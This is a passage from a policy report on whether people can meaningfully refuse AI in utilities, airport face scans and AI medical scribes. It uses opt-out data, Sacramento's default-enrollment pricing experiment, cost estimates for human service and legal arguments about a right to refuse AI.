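| California: automated decision rules | Refusal, or human review if the company chooses to offer that instead | Private utilities, probably for payment plans but not disconnections | Decisions in which a human really takes part; some hiring, admissions and work decisions | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
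| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Human review after an adverse decision | Not clearly; a payment plan might count as lending | Software that doesn't materially influence the decision | The attorney general |
| Virginia: privacy law | Refusal | Possibly, as a basic necessity | Government bodies and nonprofits | The attorney general |
| US: 2025 OMB memorandum | Human review, when appropriate | No, only federal agencies | Waivers | The agencies themselves, under OMB's oversight |
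| Spain: Law 10/2025 | A conversation with a person | Yes, whatever their size | Some rules for particular industries take priority | Consumer authorities |
| EU: rules on distance financial services | A conversation with a person | No | After signing, only in justified cases | National authorities |

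## Do rights to opt out of AI work in practice?

Few households refuse smart meters, and few patients seem to refuse the AI software that takes notes at their doctor's appointments. People who don't refuse may be content, may not know that they can refuse, or may not want an argument with the employee in front of them. A low opt-out rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a company could mistake it for consent. Evidence from airports, clinics and an electricity pricing experiment helps to separate the three explanations.

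### Face scans at airport security

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, uses face recognition to check that travelers match the photos on their IDs. By May 2025 it had introduced the technology at more than 250 airports and planned to reach about 430. The TSA describes the scan as voluntary, and an officer can check the ID by eye instead. Flying is less essential than electricity, but a passenger at the front of a security line, like an electricity customer, can't easily go elsewhere.

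In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) analyzed 420 survey responses they collected from travelers for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants the TSA to halt its use of face recognition. The responses cover trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and early June 2025.

Of the 420 respondents, 233 saw no sign about the right to decline. The other 187 saw one, but 90 of them said they still got no clear information about the program. Only four respondents said an officer had asked for their consent. A traveler in San Francisco described dozens of screens around the line, none of which mentioned opting out. The opt-out information was on a letter-sized sheet of paper, readable only from right in front of the scanner.

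Of the 411 people who gave a clear answer, 237 asked to opt out and 174 did not. Those 174 answered as follows:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could opt out | 83 | 48% |
| The scan happened before they had a chance | 48 | 28% |
| Did not feel comfortable asking, or feared the consequences | 35 | 20% |
| Simply "no" | 8 | 5% |

Only the last eight might have been content with the scan, and even they didn't say so.

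The Algorithmic Justice League found these respondents through its website, social media and newsletters, which probably attracted people who dislike face scans or had a bad experience. The same campaign told people about the right to opt out, so ordinary travelers may well know less about it than the respondents did. The survey therefore can't show what share of all passengers would like to refuse. It is more useful for identifying what makes refusing hard for those who want to.

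Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 (82%) said they had succeeded, 29 said they had not, and 13 couldn't tell. But 23 respondents said officers had given them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory or that opting out would put them on a list. Rudeness was another common complaint. Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment. That is about two-thirds of those who raised the subject but only 31% of all respondents, and people with an uneventful experience had less reason to write about it.

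How easily a traveler can opt out of the photo seems to depend largely on the officer. At the Las Vegas airport in March 2025, one officer told a traveler who asked to opt out, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." That same month, another officer there closed her lane, left a traveler waiting for five minutes, and then spent five more examining the documents. She suggested allowing the photo next time. Passengers can't know beforehand which officer they will get, so someone who is late for a flight may not want to risk a delay by opting out. Thirty respondents mentioned this kind of time pressure.

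The TSA's complaint figures give a much more favorable impression, but they may undercount complaints about face recognition because the complaint system had no category for them. The TSA identified only 97 such complaints from May 2023 to February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, or roughly 600,000 over the period.

In May 2025, after a six-year review, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, called for more transparency about the TSA's scans and stressed that they must remain optional, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Senator Jeff Merkley, an opponent of the scans who sponsored a bill to restrict them, claimed in a summary that the TSA plans to "eventually make it mandatory".

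The U.S. Senate's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), as introduced, addresses several of the problems travelers described. Members of trusted traveler programs, which offer faster screening, would learn of the opt-out from clear signs and spoken announcements as they approached the checkpoint. The TSA would have to give them an equal ability to choose either method and could not discriminate against those who opted out.

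### AI that takes notes at the doctor's office

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. It should be easy to refuse, because the patient is already talking to the doctor who controls it, and the doctor can type the notes instead.

For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025 and found 141 who used AI scribes. Of those, 89 said they routinely asked patients for consent, and 79 of the 89 said that no more than 10% of patients declined. The refusal rates are the doctors' own estimates, and doctors who use the website that hosted the survey may be keener on technology than most.

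The other 52 doctors who used the scribe did not routinely ask patients for consent. One compared it to a Dictaphone, which had never required consent. Another relied on notices around the practice and on consulting room doors. If all 141 doctors saw equally many patients and 10% of those asked declined, about 6 in every 100 patients would refuse and 37 might never be asked. Counting those 37 as having agreed would make the scribe look more popular than it is.

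Very small studies can also make refusal look rarer than it is. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead with the software. If 13% of patients refused, 21 agreements in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

Doctors may also avoid offering an AI scribe to the patients most likely to refuse it. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, observed 18 clinicians at a New York health system and surveyed 103 of its patients. Some clinicians decided when to use the scribe based on a "gut feeling" about who wouldn't like it. Doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study based on observation and interviews, also avoided introducing the scribe in some appointments.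 This may be considerate, but it means that counts of refusals leave out patients who would probably have refused.

### How the wording changes the answer

The New York patients' answers depended heavily on what they learned about the scribe. After a brief description, 84 of the 103 (82%) consented. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55%) consented, about a third fewer.

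The drop might be smaller in a real appointment, where patients may want to please their doctor. These patients were answering an hour-long paid survey that included hypothetical situations. About four in five were college graduates. They also seem to have considered both versions, so the longer one may have suggested there was something to worry about. Still, a clinic that uses the short version can't assume that its patients would agree to the long one.

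Doctors may also not be able to give patients a fuller explanation. Many of the doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* struggled to answer questions about where the data went, who could access it and what a breach would mean. The study suggests moving part of the consent process online before the visit and giving patients a visible way to pause the recording. In emergency departments, some patients can't consent at all because they are unconscious or confused. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes this problem as unresolved.

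The people the software works worst for may find it hardest to refuse. About a third of the British scribe users reported more errors in appointments with patients whose main language wasn't English. Those patients have a good reason to decline, but they may have trouble following an explanation in English.

Some patients refuse silently by withholding information. In the New York survey, 42 patients said they would be likely to censor themselves about sexual health if the scribe was on, and 36 said the same about mental health. A patient who agrees to the recording but leaves out a symptom counts as having consented, even though they have protected their privacy in a way that makes their care worse.

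Vermont's H.84, which the governor signed on April 20, 2026, allows recording of telemedicine and telephone consultations only when both the patient and the provider consent, according to the law firm Downs Rachlin Martin's *2026 Legislative Summary* (2026). Silence should not count as consent under such a rule. But a consent requirement alone doesn't determine how much the doctor has to explain, and in New York the amount of explanation made a difference of 27 patients in 103.

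Better explanations won't satisfy everyone. Some respondents in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* opposed the use of AI under any circumstances. The study concludes that patients need meaningful opportunities to refuse.

### What happened when Sacramento changed the default

The clearest evidence on how to interpret customers' silence when they are given a choice comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. From 2011 to 2013, SMUD, Sacramento's electric utility, tested how many households would accept electricity prices that vary by time of day, and whether having to ask for them changed that number.

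*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a test of two electricity price plans by the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD). One plan charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, and the other charged 27 cents during those hours every working day. Both were slightly cheaper than the standard rate at other times. For each plan, SMUD randomly chose one group of households to invite to join and another to enroll automatically, with the option to leave. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have liked the plans equally.

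| Plan | How households got onto it | Households assigned | On the plan in June 2012 | On the plan in September 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve days | Had to ask | 9,190 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Twelve days | Automatic, could leave | 846 | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Every working day | Had to ask | 12,735 | 19.3% | 18.1% |
| Every working day | Automatic, could leave | 2,407 | 97.9% | 92.6% |

The percentages leave out households that had moved.

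For the twelve-day plan, 4.0% of households cared enough to leave when SMUD enrolled them automatically, and 20.1% cared enough to join when invited. The remaining 75.9% would have stayed with whatever SMUD gave them. If SMUD had only used automatic enrollment, it could have announced that 96% accepted the plan, and if it had only sent invitations, a critic could have announced that 80% rejected it, but both figures would have consisted mostly of this 75.9%.

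Few of the households that had to opt in joined, even though SMUD sent them two packets with reply cards, hung notices on their doors and ran a two-month phone campaign. The automatically enrolled households got one packet and a reminder postcard, and could leave by phone, text or email.

Fowlie and colleagues then tested several explanations. If households had compared the plans carefully, those that stood to save the most should have been the most likely to take part, but there was almost no such pattern. Of the households that left the twelve-day plan, 48% would have paid less on it without changing their habits. The trouble of switching would have had to be implausibly large to explain the results, and procrastination could explain only a small part of them.

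Inattention best fit the evidence on why customers stayed with the default. It may have been sensible, because the new prices would have changed monthly bills by less than $10 for more than nine in ten households. Customers also generally trusted SMUD, which may have led them to assume the default was good for them.

People did become aware of the plan, however. On the twelve expensive days, households that had gone along with automatic enrollment cut their use by about 0.24 kilowatts in the peak hours, compared with 0.66 for those that had asked to join. Customers could return to the standard rate at any time, yet only 7.0% of the automatically enrolled households on this plan dropped out over 16 months, close to the 5.7% of those that had chosen it. Staying on after a summer of bills is better evidence of acceptance than ignoring a letter, though some of those households may not have given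 it much thought.

Customers who miss the notice about an AI risk score may never see any sign of it again, whereas those who miss the letter about a new price plan will see the plan on every bill and have another chance to object.

The experiment can't show how large the default effect would be for AI. People may pay more attention to a device that records them, or to software that can deny them a loan, than to a few dollars a month. SMUD also left out some households, including those in its medical assistance programs. But the results make it very hard to defend treating a 4% opt-out rate as evidence that the other 96% consented.

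Who takes part in a study can also affect its results. In a smaller experiment in Los Alamos, which Fowlie and colleagues describe, 64% of households chose a new price plan when invited. Those households had already volunteered for the experiment, so they were presumably more willing than most to try something new. The airport survey also used volunteers, who were probably more willing than most to object.

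### Getting past a chatbot

The number of customers who ask a company for a human can be misread in the same way. Suppose 1,000 customers want to get past a chatbot, but only 600 find out how to ask, and the company connects 570 of them within three minutes. It can truthfully report that it answered 95% of requests promptly, although 430 of the 1,000 did not get prompt help. The 400 who never found the option made no request, so in the company's records they look the same as customers who were satisfied with the chatbot.

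Spain's customer service law addresses part of this problem by barring companies from hiding the option to reach a person. A regulator could check the rest by having testers contact each company with the same billing problem and record whether they reached a person, how long it took and whether that person could correct the bill. Measuring only response times wouldn't identify companies that quickly connect people to staff who can't help.

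### Which of the five tests fails most often

The table applies the five tests of meaningful refusal to the airport, clinic and electricity cases.

| Test | Airport face scans | AI notes at the doctor's | Sacramento's price plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Officially, but officers turned down some requests | Not by every doctor | Yes |
| Known | Often not | Sometimes not, or only in outline | SMUD told everyone, but many probably paid little attention |
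| Affordable | No fee, but sometimes a delay | Probably, since the doctor can type instead | Yes |
| Service intact | Usually, though some people faced extra screening | Probably, with less eye contact while the doctor types | Yes |
| Actually stops | Usually, but a camera aimed at the line may still capture the person's face | Yes, if the doctor turns the software off | Yes |

In these cases, opt-outs fail most often because people don't know about them. The fee is the most obvious obstacle to refusing a smart meter, but a free opt-out can fail just as completely if nobody mentions it. At airports, lack of awareness is also the easiest problem to fix, because an officer already talks to each passenger and could mention the option.

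Sacramento's plans come close to passing all five tests, but about three quarters of households went along with whichever default they were given. The tests can therefore show that people were able to refuse, but not that those who didn't refuse had agreed.

### Are most people simply content?

One plausible reason few people refuse is that few people mind, and some evidence supports this. In the New York survey, 77 of the 103 patients said they were comfortable with their doctor using the scribe, and several said they trusted their doctor to choose good tools. Few customers refuse smart meters even where doing so is free, as in Vermont. Many people may reasonably decide that the matter isn't worth the time it would take to research.

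Comparing an opt-out with an opt-in, as SMUD did, shows how many people have a strong enough view to act, but not which way the others lean. People who would be mildly pleased or mildly annoyed by a new tariff may all leave the letter about it unopened.

Asking everyone to choose would be more informative. A utility could have each customer pick one of two meters before installation, with no default. If about as few people refused as under the usual opt-out, most customers who don't opt out are probably content. If 30% refused, the low opt-out rate greatly understates customers' reluctance.

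A survey of randomly chosen customers who had not refused would also help if it asked whether they knew they could. If contentment explains why they didn't refuse, most should have known and not minded. Researchers could also remove one obstacle at a time and count the refusals. Vermont's S.213, a bill to allow fees for refusing smart meters, could have shown the effect of adding an obstacle, but Downs Rachlin Martin lists it among the bills that did not pass in 2026.

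The TSA could test within weeks whether passengers mind having their photo taken. Officers in randomly chosen lanes would ask each passenger, "Photo or manual check?", while the other lanes carried on as before. If nearly everyone in both sets of lanes had their photo taken, that would be good evidence that passengers don't mind it.

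## Which smart meter protections could carry over to AI?

The rules that protect people from unwanted smart meters are mostly designed around a worker arriving on a particular day to install a particular device. A utility can add AI to its phone line or billing system overnight without changing anything in its customers' homes. Some meter protections would work for AI with modest changes, while others depend on having a device to refuse.

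### Where the comparison fails

A family that refuses a smart meter refuses one device. If the family in Greenfield instead asked its utility to stop using AI on its account, the request might cover the chat agent, the summaries staff read during calls, the score that predicts late payment and the analysis of meter readings. Each of these programs could come from a different supplier. The utility would have to mark the account so that all four programs skipped it, and make sure the mark still worked after every software update.

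The family would also struggle to check the result, because a letter refusing a payment plan reads the same whether software or an employee made the decision. It would help if customers could request a record of which programs had processed their account.

Going back to the old technology is hard even with meters. In Iowa, Alliant Energy lets customers keep an analog meter only until it fails, then installs a digital one that doesn't transmit. Its supplier no longer makes analog meters, but the company still had 160,000 in storage, according to *Utilities board approves Alliant rate hike* (Hallman, 2020). A lawyer for one of the objectors wanted customers to receive one of these when theirs broke, but Alliant resisted.

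A company that hands payment plan decisions over to software doesn't keep spare employees who could take them back. Experienced staff leave, and those who stay lose practice. RMIT Vietnam's *Avoiding AI is hard* argues more broadly that nobody can simply turn AI off once crucial systems such as health care and transport depend on it.

### Notice before the software starts

Customers in Massachusetts and Colorado get letters about smart meters 90, 60 and 30 days before installation. Similar notice would be most useful for AI that affects customers individually, such as payment scoring or software that works out which appliances they use.

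Without an installation date, a regulator would need to choose another event that requires a letter to customers. A practical rule would require notice when software starts to influence a new kind of decision or use a new kind of data. This would work better than announcing every software update, which would send customers too many letters, or announcing only new systems, which would miss an old billing program that had gained the ability to make predictions.

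Many people would still ignore the letter. Most households in Sacramento's pricing experiment kept whatever pricing plan the utility gave them, and Kane notes that most internet users don't read the terms before using an app. A company could reach more of the affected people by repeating the notice when it matters, such as in a letter refusing a payment plan. The rule would need an exception for theft detection.

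### What a human alternative would cost

A customer who refuses a smart meter gets a different kind of meter. For a customer who refuses a chat agent or an automated decision about a payment plan, the equivalent is an employee who can read the original records and has the authority to decide. The company would have to keep enough employees practiced in this work, and it would object mainly to the expense.

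The following example uses invented but plausible numbers:

- The utility has one million customers.
- Each person who chooses the human service contacts the company three times a year for ten minutes, or half an hour in total.
- An employee costs $60,000 a year and spends 1,200 hours on customers' requests, which comes to $50 an hour.
- The company needs at least five employees to keep the line open, however few people call.
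- A supervisor, training and a way to work without AI summaries cost another $200,000 a year.

| People who choose a human | Employees needed | Total cost per year | Yearly cost per user, if only users pay | Yearly cost per customer, if everyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | $500,000 | $500 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | 5 | $500,000 | $50 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | 42 | $2.72 million | $27 | $2.72 |
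| 300,000 | 125 | $7.7 million | $26 | $7.70 |

A thousand users would need only 500 of the 6,000 hours that five employees can work, so they would mostly be paying for employees to wait by the phone. If half of them stopped using the service because of the $500 charge, the rest would owe $1,000 each, the same spiral that the fee formula predicts for meters. If all customers shared the cost, each would pay 50 cents a year.

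Fixed costs also matter in real metering. According to Yip-Kikugawa, Southern California Edison calculated that reading a meter four times a year instead of twelve would reduce the monthly cost from $25 to $19. Cutting visits by two thirds would therefore save only 24%.

Charging everyone would lead more customers to choose a human, including some who would have been happy with the chatbot. The table suggests that a utility could absorb the extra demand. Even if 30% of customers chose a human, each customer would pay $7.70 a year, compared with $36 if the same share refused smart meters and manual readings cost $10 a month. The $7.70 figure assumes short calls, and would rise to $22.70 if each call took half an hour.

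A utility that keeps a team for difficult cases anyway could use it to serve customers who refuse AI. If the team had spare time and could already work without AI summaries, each extra customer would cost about $25 a year, which could be much cheaper than building a separate service.

A small human team would struggle to answer all the calls during a storm, though. If 1,000 of the customers who rely on it lost power and each called for five minutes, five employees would need almost 17 hours to answer them all. Many people who want to discuss a debt with a human would presumably accept a recorded message about an outage, so the company should let them refuse AI for some purposes and use it for others.

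### Who already pays for the humans?

In February 2019 the Iowa Utilities Board refused to let Alliant charge customers $15 a month for opting out of smart meters, because their basic rates already included the cost of reading meters, according to the Washington Evening Journal's *Utilities board rules against smart meter opt-out charge* (2019). This reason for making refusal free applies especially well to AI. The present opt-out fee of $4.06 came in January 2020, in the same ruling that set new electricity rates.

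When a utility introduces a chat agent, its rates usually still include the wages of the people who used to answer the phone. If the utility charged extra for talking to a person, customers would pay for that person twice until the regulator next reviewed the rates. A regulator could therefore forbid the charge at first and examine the costs at the next review.

Customers could also ask not to pay for the AI they refuse. Dakota Electric's *Advanced Meter Opt Out AMO Rider 60.0 and 60.1* (2022) sets an $11.45 monthly fee for members who opt out of advanced meters but exempts them from the member-owned utility's separate charge for advanced grid equipment. A similar exemption for AI would be hard to calculate, because software costs are mixed in with other overheads and customers who avoid the chatbot may still benefit from AI that speeds up repairs. A cap on the fee for refusing AI would be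 easier to enforce.

### Asking before using detailed data

Consent for detailed data best fits software that infers a household's appliances and routines. The *Naperville* judges suggested a different form of this protection, and EDF already asks for such consent in France.

For AI, the question would have to cover what the company wants to find out as well as which readings it collects. Kane explains how companies can fill in what a person withholds. Someone may turn off location tracking in a social media app but leave it on for a ride service, and a company that combines the two sources recovers the missing information. A utility could similarly estimate a family's appliance use from a questionnaire. A rule against profiling a household's routines without permission would prevent this, but a rule limited to 15-minute readings would not.

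Companies would object that missing data makes their software worse. If mostly well-off families agree to share their readings, for example, a forecast trained on that data may be inaccurate for poorer neighborhoods. This is a real drawback, but a company can reduce it by paying a representative sample of households to take part.

Better consent forms also won't ensure that customers understand what they're agreeing to. Kane doubts that researchers can fully explain risks such as biased results or later uses of the data, and says the way the software reaches its conclusions is still largely a "black box". This makes the default especially important. If the company may use only coarse data until a customer agrees to more, customers are protected without having to understand the software.

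### Keeping the service when refusing

States that let households refuse a smart meter also let them keep their electricity. A company is unlikely to cut someone off for avoiding its chatbot, but it might withhold part of the service, as British Gas did with extra emergency credit. A useful rule for AI would therefore cover payment plans, emergency credit and reconnection, as well as the supply itself.

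Some benefits depend on the software, such as a discount for letting the utility control a car charger. To stop companies from using this as an excuse to withhold other benefits, the rule could make them show that they can't provide a benefit without AI.

An opt-out is harder to justify for fraud detection in banking. If one customer could switch it off, thieves who took over that account would be able to steal from it more easily, and other customers might share the losses. A bank could reasonably refuse to switch it off but let anyone whose payment the software has blocked prove their identity to an employee.

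### A person before the cut-off

If AI software ranks customers for disconnection, an employee would have to check more than the address and the bill before disconnecting anyone. The employee should see why the software selected that customer, look for medical notes and recent payments, and be able to cancel the order. This would go further than *Memphis Light*, which covers only disputed bills.

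The check would be cheap compared with what it might prevent. At $50 an hour, a ten-minute check would cost $8.33. Checking all 13.4 million American cut-offs in 2024 would have cost about $112 million, less than a quarter of what customers would have paid for reconnection if the fee were $40 each.

A tired employee might approve whatever appears on the screen. A regulator could check for this by adding test cases that staff should clearly stop, such as one involving a customer with a valid medical certificate, and counting how many they do stop. Even a careful review of the file would miss what a worker can learn on the doorstep, so the review should supplement the visit where the law still requires one.

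### Accommodation for people the software harms

Pennsylvania exempts customers from its smart meter mandate if they prove that the meter makes their service unsafe or unreasonable. A similar exception for AI would help people with speech impairments who are repeatedly misunderstood by a voice agent, or people whose medical conditions are repeatedly missing from the AI summaries that staff read.

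Pennsylvania's standard of proof would not transfer well to AI. Customers with health complaints needed expert witnesses, and an expert can't test a company's private software without access to it. It would be fairer to ask the customer only for evidence of the result, such as a recording of three failed calls, and then require the company to show that its system works for that person or provide an alternative. Some people with weak claims would be accommodated, but if the accommodation is a conversation with an employee, each such case would cost the company perhaps $25 a year.

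Disability law may also be more useful here than it was against California's meter fees, because it has recognized deafness and speech impairments for decades. Yip-Kikugawa cites a federal rule against charging disabled people extra for aids that give them equal treatment, and that rule would count against a fee for reaching a human. But a company might argue that its phone line falls outside the relevant part of the Americans with Disabilities Act, as the meter service did according to the judge's draft.

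An exception for harm leaves out people who object on principle. It would work best as an addition to a general right to refuse, for cases where the ordinary alternative isn't enough.

### Can a town refuse for its residents?

One person's refusal does little against a system that serves a whole neighborhood, so some opponents of smart meters tried to refuse as a group. Eight California counties, cities and towns asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to let local governments opt out for everyone in their area. They said the commission would keep control of the program and pointed out that it already involved local governments in decisions about cell towers.

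Judge Yip-Kikugawa rejected the request in the 2014 proposed decision. California's constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has assigned to the commission, and the commission can't give cities that authority unless a statute allows it. The judge found the cell tower comparison unhelpful because the legislature had made the commission responsible for statewide energy supply and the grid's reliability. The draft also said that condominium associations could not refuse smart meters on behalf of their residents.

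Southern California Edison also argued that a town's refusal would be unfair to residents who wanted smart meters. They would lose the meters, along with special rates and up-to-date information about their electricity use, and might have to pay for a choice they opposed. Other utilities argued that "community" had no workable definition and that a fee charged to a whole town could count as a tax.

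Iowa came to the opposite conclusion. In 2019, its regulator ordered Alliant to let whole areas opt out. The regulator then rejected Alliant's first plan and told the company to meet with two interested cities, Fairfield and Vedic City, according to KRIB's *Alliant asked to make some changes to new meter proposal*. Today an approved community can choose nonstandard meters for its residential customers, and either the community or the eligible residents pay the fees. This design would avoid much of California's legal problem, because the regulator approves the terms and the town only chooses whether to use them.

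Fairfield shows both the appeal and the danger of group refusal. Hallman reported that by early 2020, 1,637 households there, or 20%, had kept their analog meters, while fewer than 1% of Alliant's customers across Iowa had opted out. Residents had campaigned hard, and seven of the nine witnesses against smart meters at the regulator's hearings came from the town. But if Fairfield had opted out for everyone, the other 6,500 or so households would have been included without asking to be. At the individual rate of $4.06 a month, total opt-out charges would have risen from about $80,000 a year to $400,000.

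A better design would let the town vote on the default and let each resident choose otherwise. The vote would still have a large effect, but a resident who wanted a smart meter could have one.

Group refusal could also cost less per home. The Utility Reform Network blamed California's high monthly costs partly on meter readers no longer visiting every home along a route. If a whole town kept manual meters, a reader would visit every home again. Similarly, if all 10,000 people in a town wanted human customer service, they would keep the five employees in the example busy.

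A town could plausibly refuse AI analysis chips in its meters or AI profiling of its residents' appliance use, but not the AI forecasts used to run a regional grid. Residents whose city owns the utility may not need a special tariff, because they can press the city council to set the policy.

### Approval before deployment

A regulator could decide whether a utility may use an AI system before the system affects anyone. This protection best suits forecasting and grid control, since households cannot meaningfully opt out of them.

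Requiring regulators to approve a program in advance does not by itself guarantee that customers can refuse it. The California commission authorized the large utilities' smart meter programs between 2006 and 2010, but PG&E's customers could not opt out until 2012. AI might receive even less scrutiny, because a utility that adds an AI feature to software it already pays for may have no new expense to justify.

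*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes stronger public control over AI that cities use to judge streets and visualize changes to them. A city would need democratic authorization to use such a system, would keep records of what residents dispute, and could pause, revise or retire the system. A utility regulator could approve an AI system's purpose, data and acceptable error rate. Updates within those limits would not need a new hearing, but the regulator could order a pause if errors rose.

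Pausing grid software might itself cause blackouts if operators had nothing else to use. The approval could therefore require the company to keep an older forecasting method running and test it regularly, which would preserve a fallback that companies otherwise tend to lose when they adopt AI. This would cost money every year and might look wasteful until operators needed it.

Mushkani's studies in Montreal also show how hard it is to find out what a community wants. In 2,100 comparisons of AI-generated images of public spaces, people had no preference 52.4% of the time. In another project, 12 people rated 120 street images, and a model extended their judgments to 45,000. Mushkani does not claim that the resulting map represents the views of the whole city, and a utility that consulted a dozen customers should not claim to know what all its customers want.

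### Leaving the system or helping to run it

The phrase "right to AI" has two meanings in this debate. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use it for people's right to help govern the AI that affects them. They compare AI to utilities and argue that such infrastructure needs to be managed collectively. At the lowest level of their four-level model, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. At the second, companies take limited account of users' views, and at the third, governments set the rules. At the highest, citizens have real authority, for example through assemblies that oversee how AI is used. Local AI councils could begin as advisers and later gain the power to decide.

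One of their examples suggests how this might work for payment plans. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations together designed software for allocating donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it gave more priority to organizations in poorer areas than the human-led method had, and participants said they trusted the process more. Customers in debt could similarly help decide whether a payment score may include a missed bill from three years ago. Changing the score's rules could help people who never knew they could refuse it, while one customer's refusal leaves the score the same for everyone else.

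The paper acknowledges weaknesses in collective control. Companies may invite people to meetings without giving them any power, communities may lack money and expertise, and a local majority may be prejudiced. A person who loses the vote also remains subject to the AI, so collective control can't fully replace the ability to opt out.

Da Ros (2025) argues for a right to refuse AI, drawing on constitutional protections for the environment, human dignity and freedom of thought. Her article, *Il diritto di rifiutare l'intelligenza artificiale*, appeared in the Italian *BioLaw Journal* in February 2026. She compares refusing AI to refusing medical treatment and to conscientious objection, which means refusing on moral grounds to do what the law requires. She accepts that no law yet states a general right to refuse.

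Her environmental argument is weak for a utility customer. One study she cites estimated that a single query to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, uses 0.43 watt-hours. Boiling the Greenfield family's kettle for three minutes uses as much electricity as about 230 such queries. Freedom of thought matters more to someone who has to use AI at work than to someone whose utility uses it to process their bill. Dignity is the most relevant to essential services, because a person asking for more time to pay may reasonably want to explain their situation to someone who can understand it.

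Da Ros also discusses the other "right to AI", a right to receive services that AI has improved. The Italian scholar Carlo Casonato proposed it, partly by inverting Europe's rule on automated decisions so that people could insist on software's involvement as well as a human's. In 2018, an Ontario court objected to a lawyer's bill for legal research and remarked that AI would have significantly reduced the preparation time. If AI makes a service faster or more accurate, a professional who refuses to use it may leave the client with a higher bill or a worse result.

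Da Ros replies that a right to a technology must not become a duty to accept it, and that a doctor who works without AI still protects patients' health by ordinary means. That reply will become less convincing if AI diagnosis becomes much better than those ordinary means. A patient who declines AI mainly risks their own health, whereas a doctor who declines it risks the patient's. The case for refusal is therefore stronger for the people who receive a service than for those who provide it.

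Kane questions whether individual consent can work at all when people can't follow where their data goes. Kane still wants institutions to seek meaningful consent wherever they can, but also points to organized resistance, such as California rideshare drivers campaigning for more regulation of self-driving cars. A group can hire experts and bargain in a way that a person reading a consent form can't.

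The case against refusal is most persuasive when refusal burdens other people. Yip-Kikugawa argued that California needed smart meters for several state policies, including those on renewable energy. One household opting out hardly affects those policies, but widespread refusal could. Theft detection becomes less useful when even a few homes are missing. A request to speak to an employee affects other customers very little, so this argument gives a company much less reason to deny it.

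It is harder to decide whether customers should be able to refuse payment scoring, because unpaid debts can be added to everyone's bills. Customers who expect a bad score may be the most likely to refuse one, and an employee who knows this could treat the refusal as a warning sign. A right to refuse would then hurt the people who used it, unless the rules also kept the employee from seeing who had opted out or why the case had come to them.
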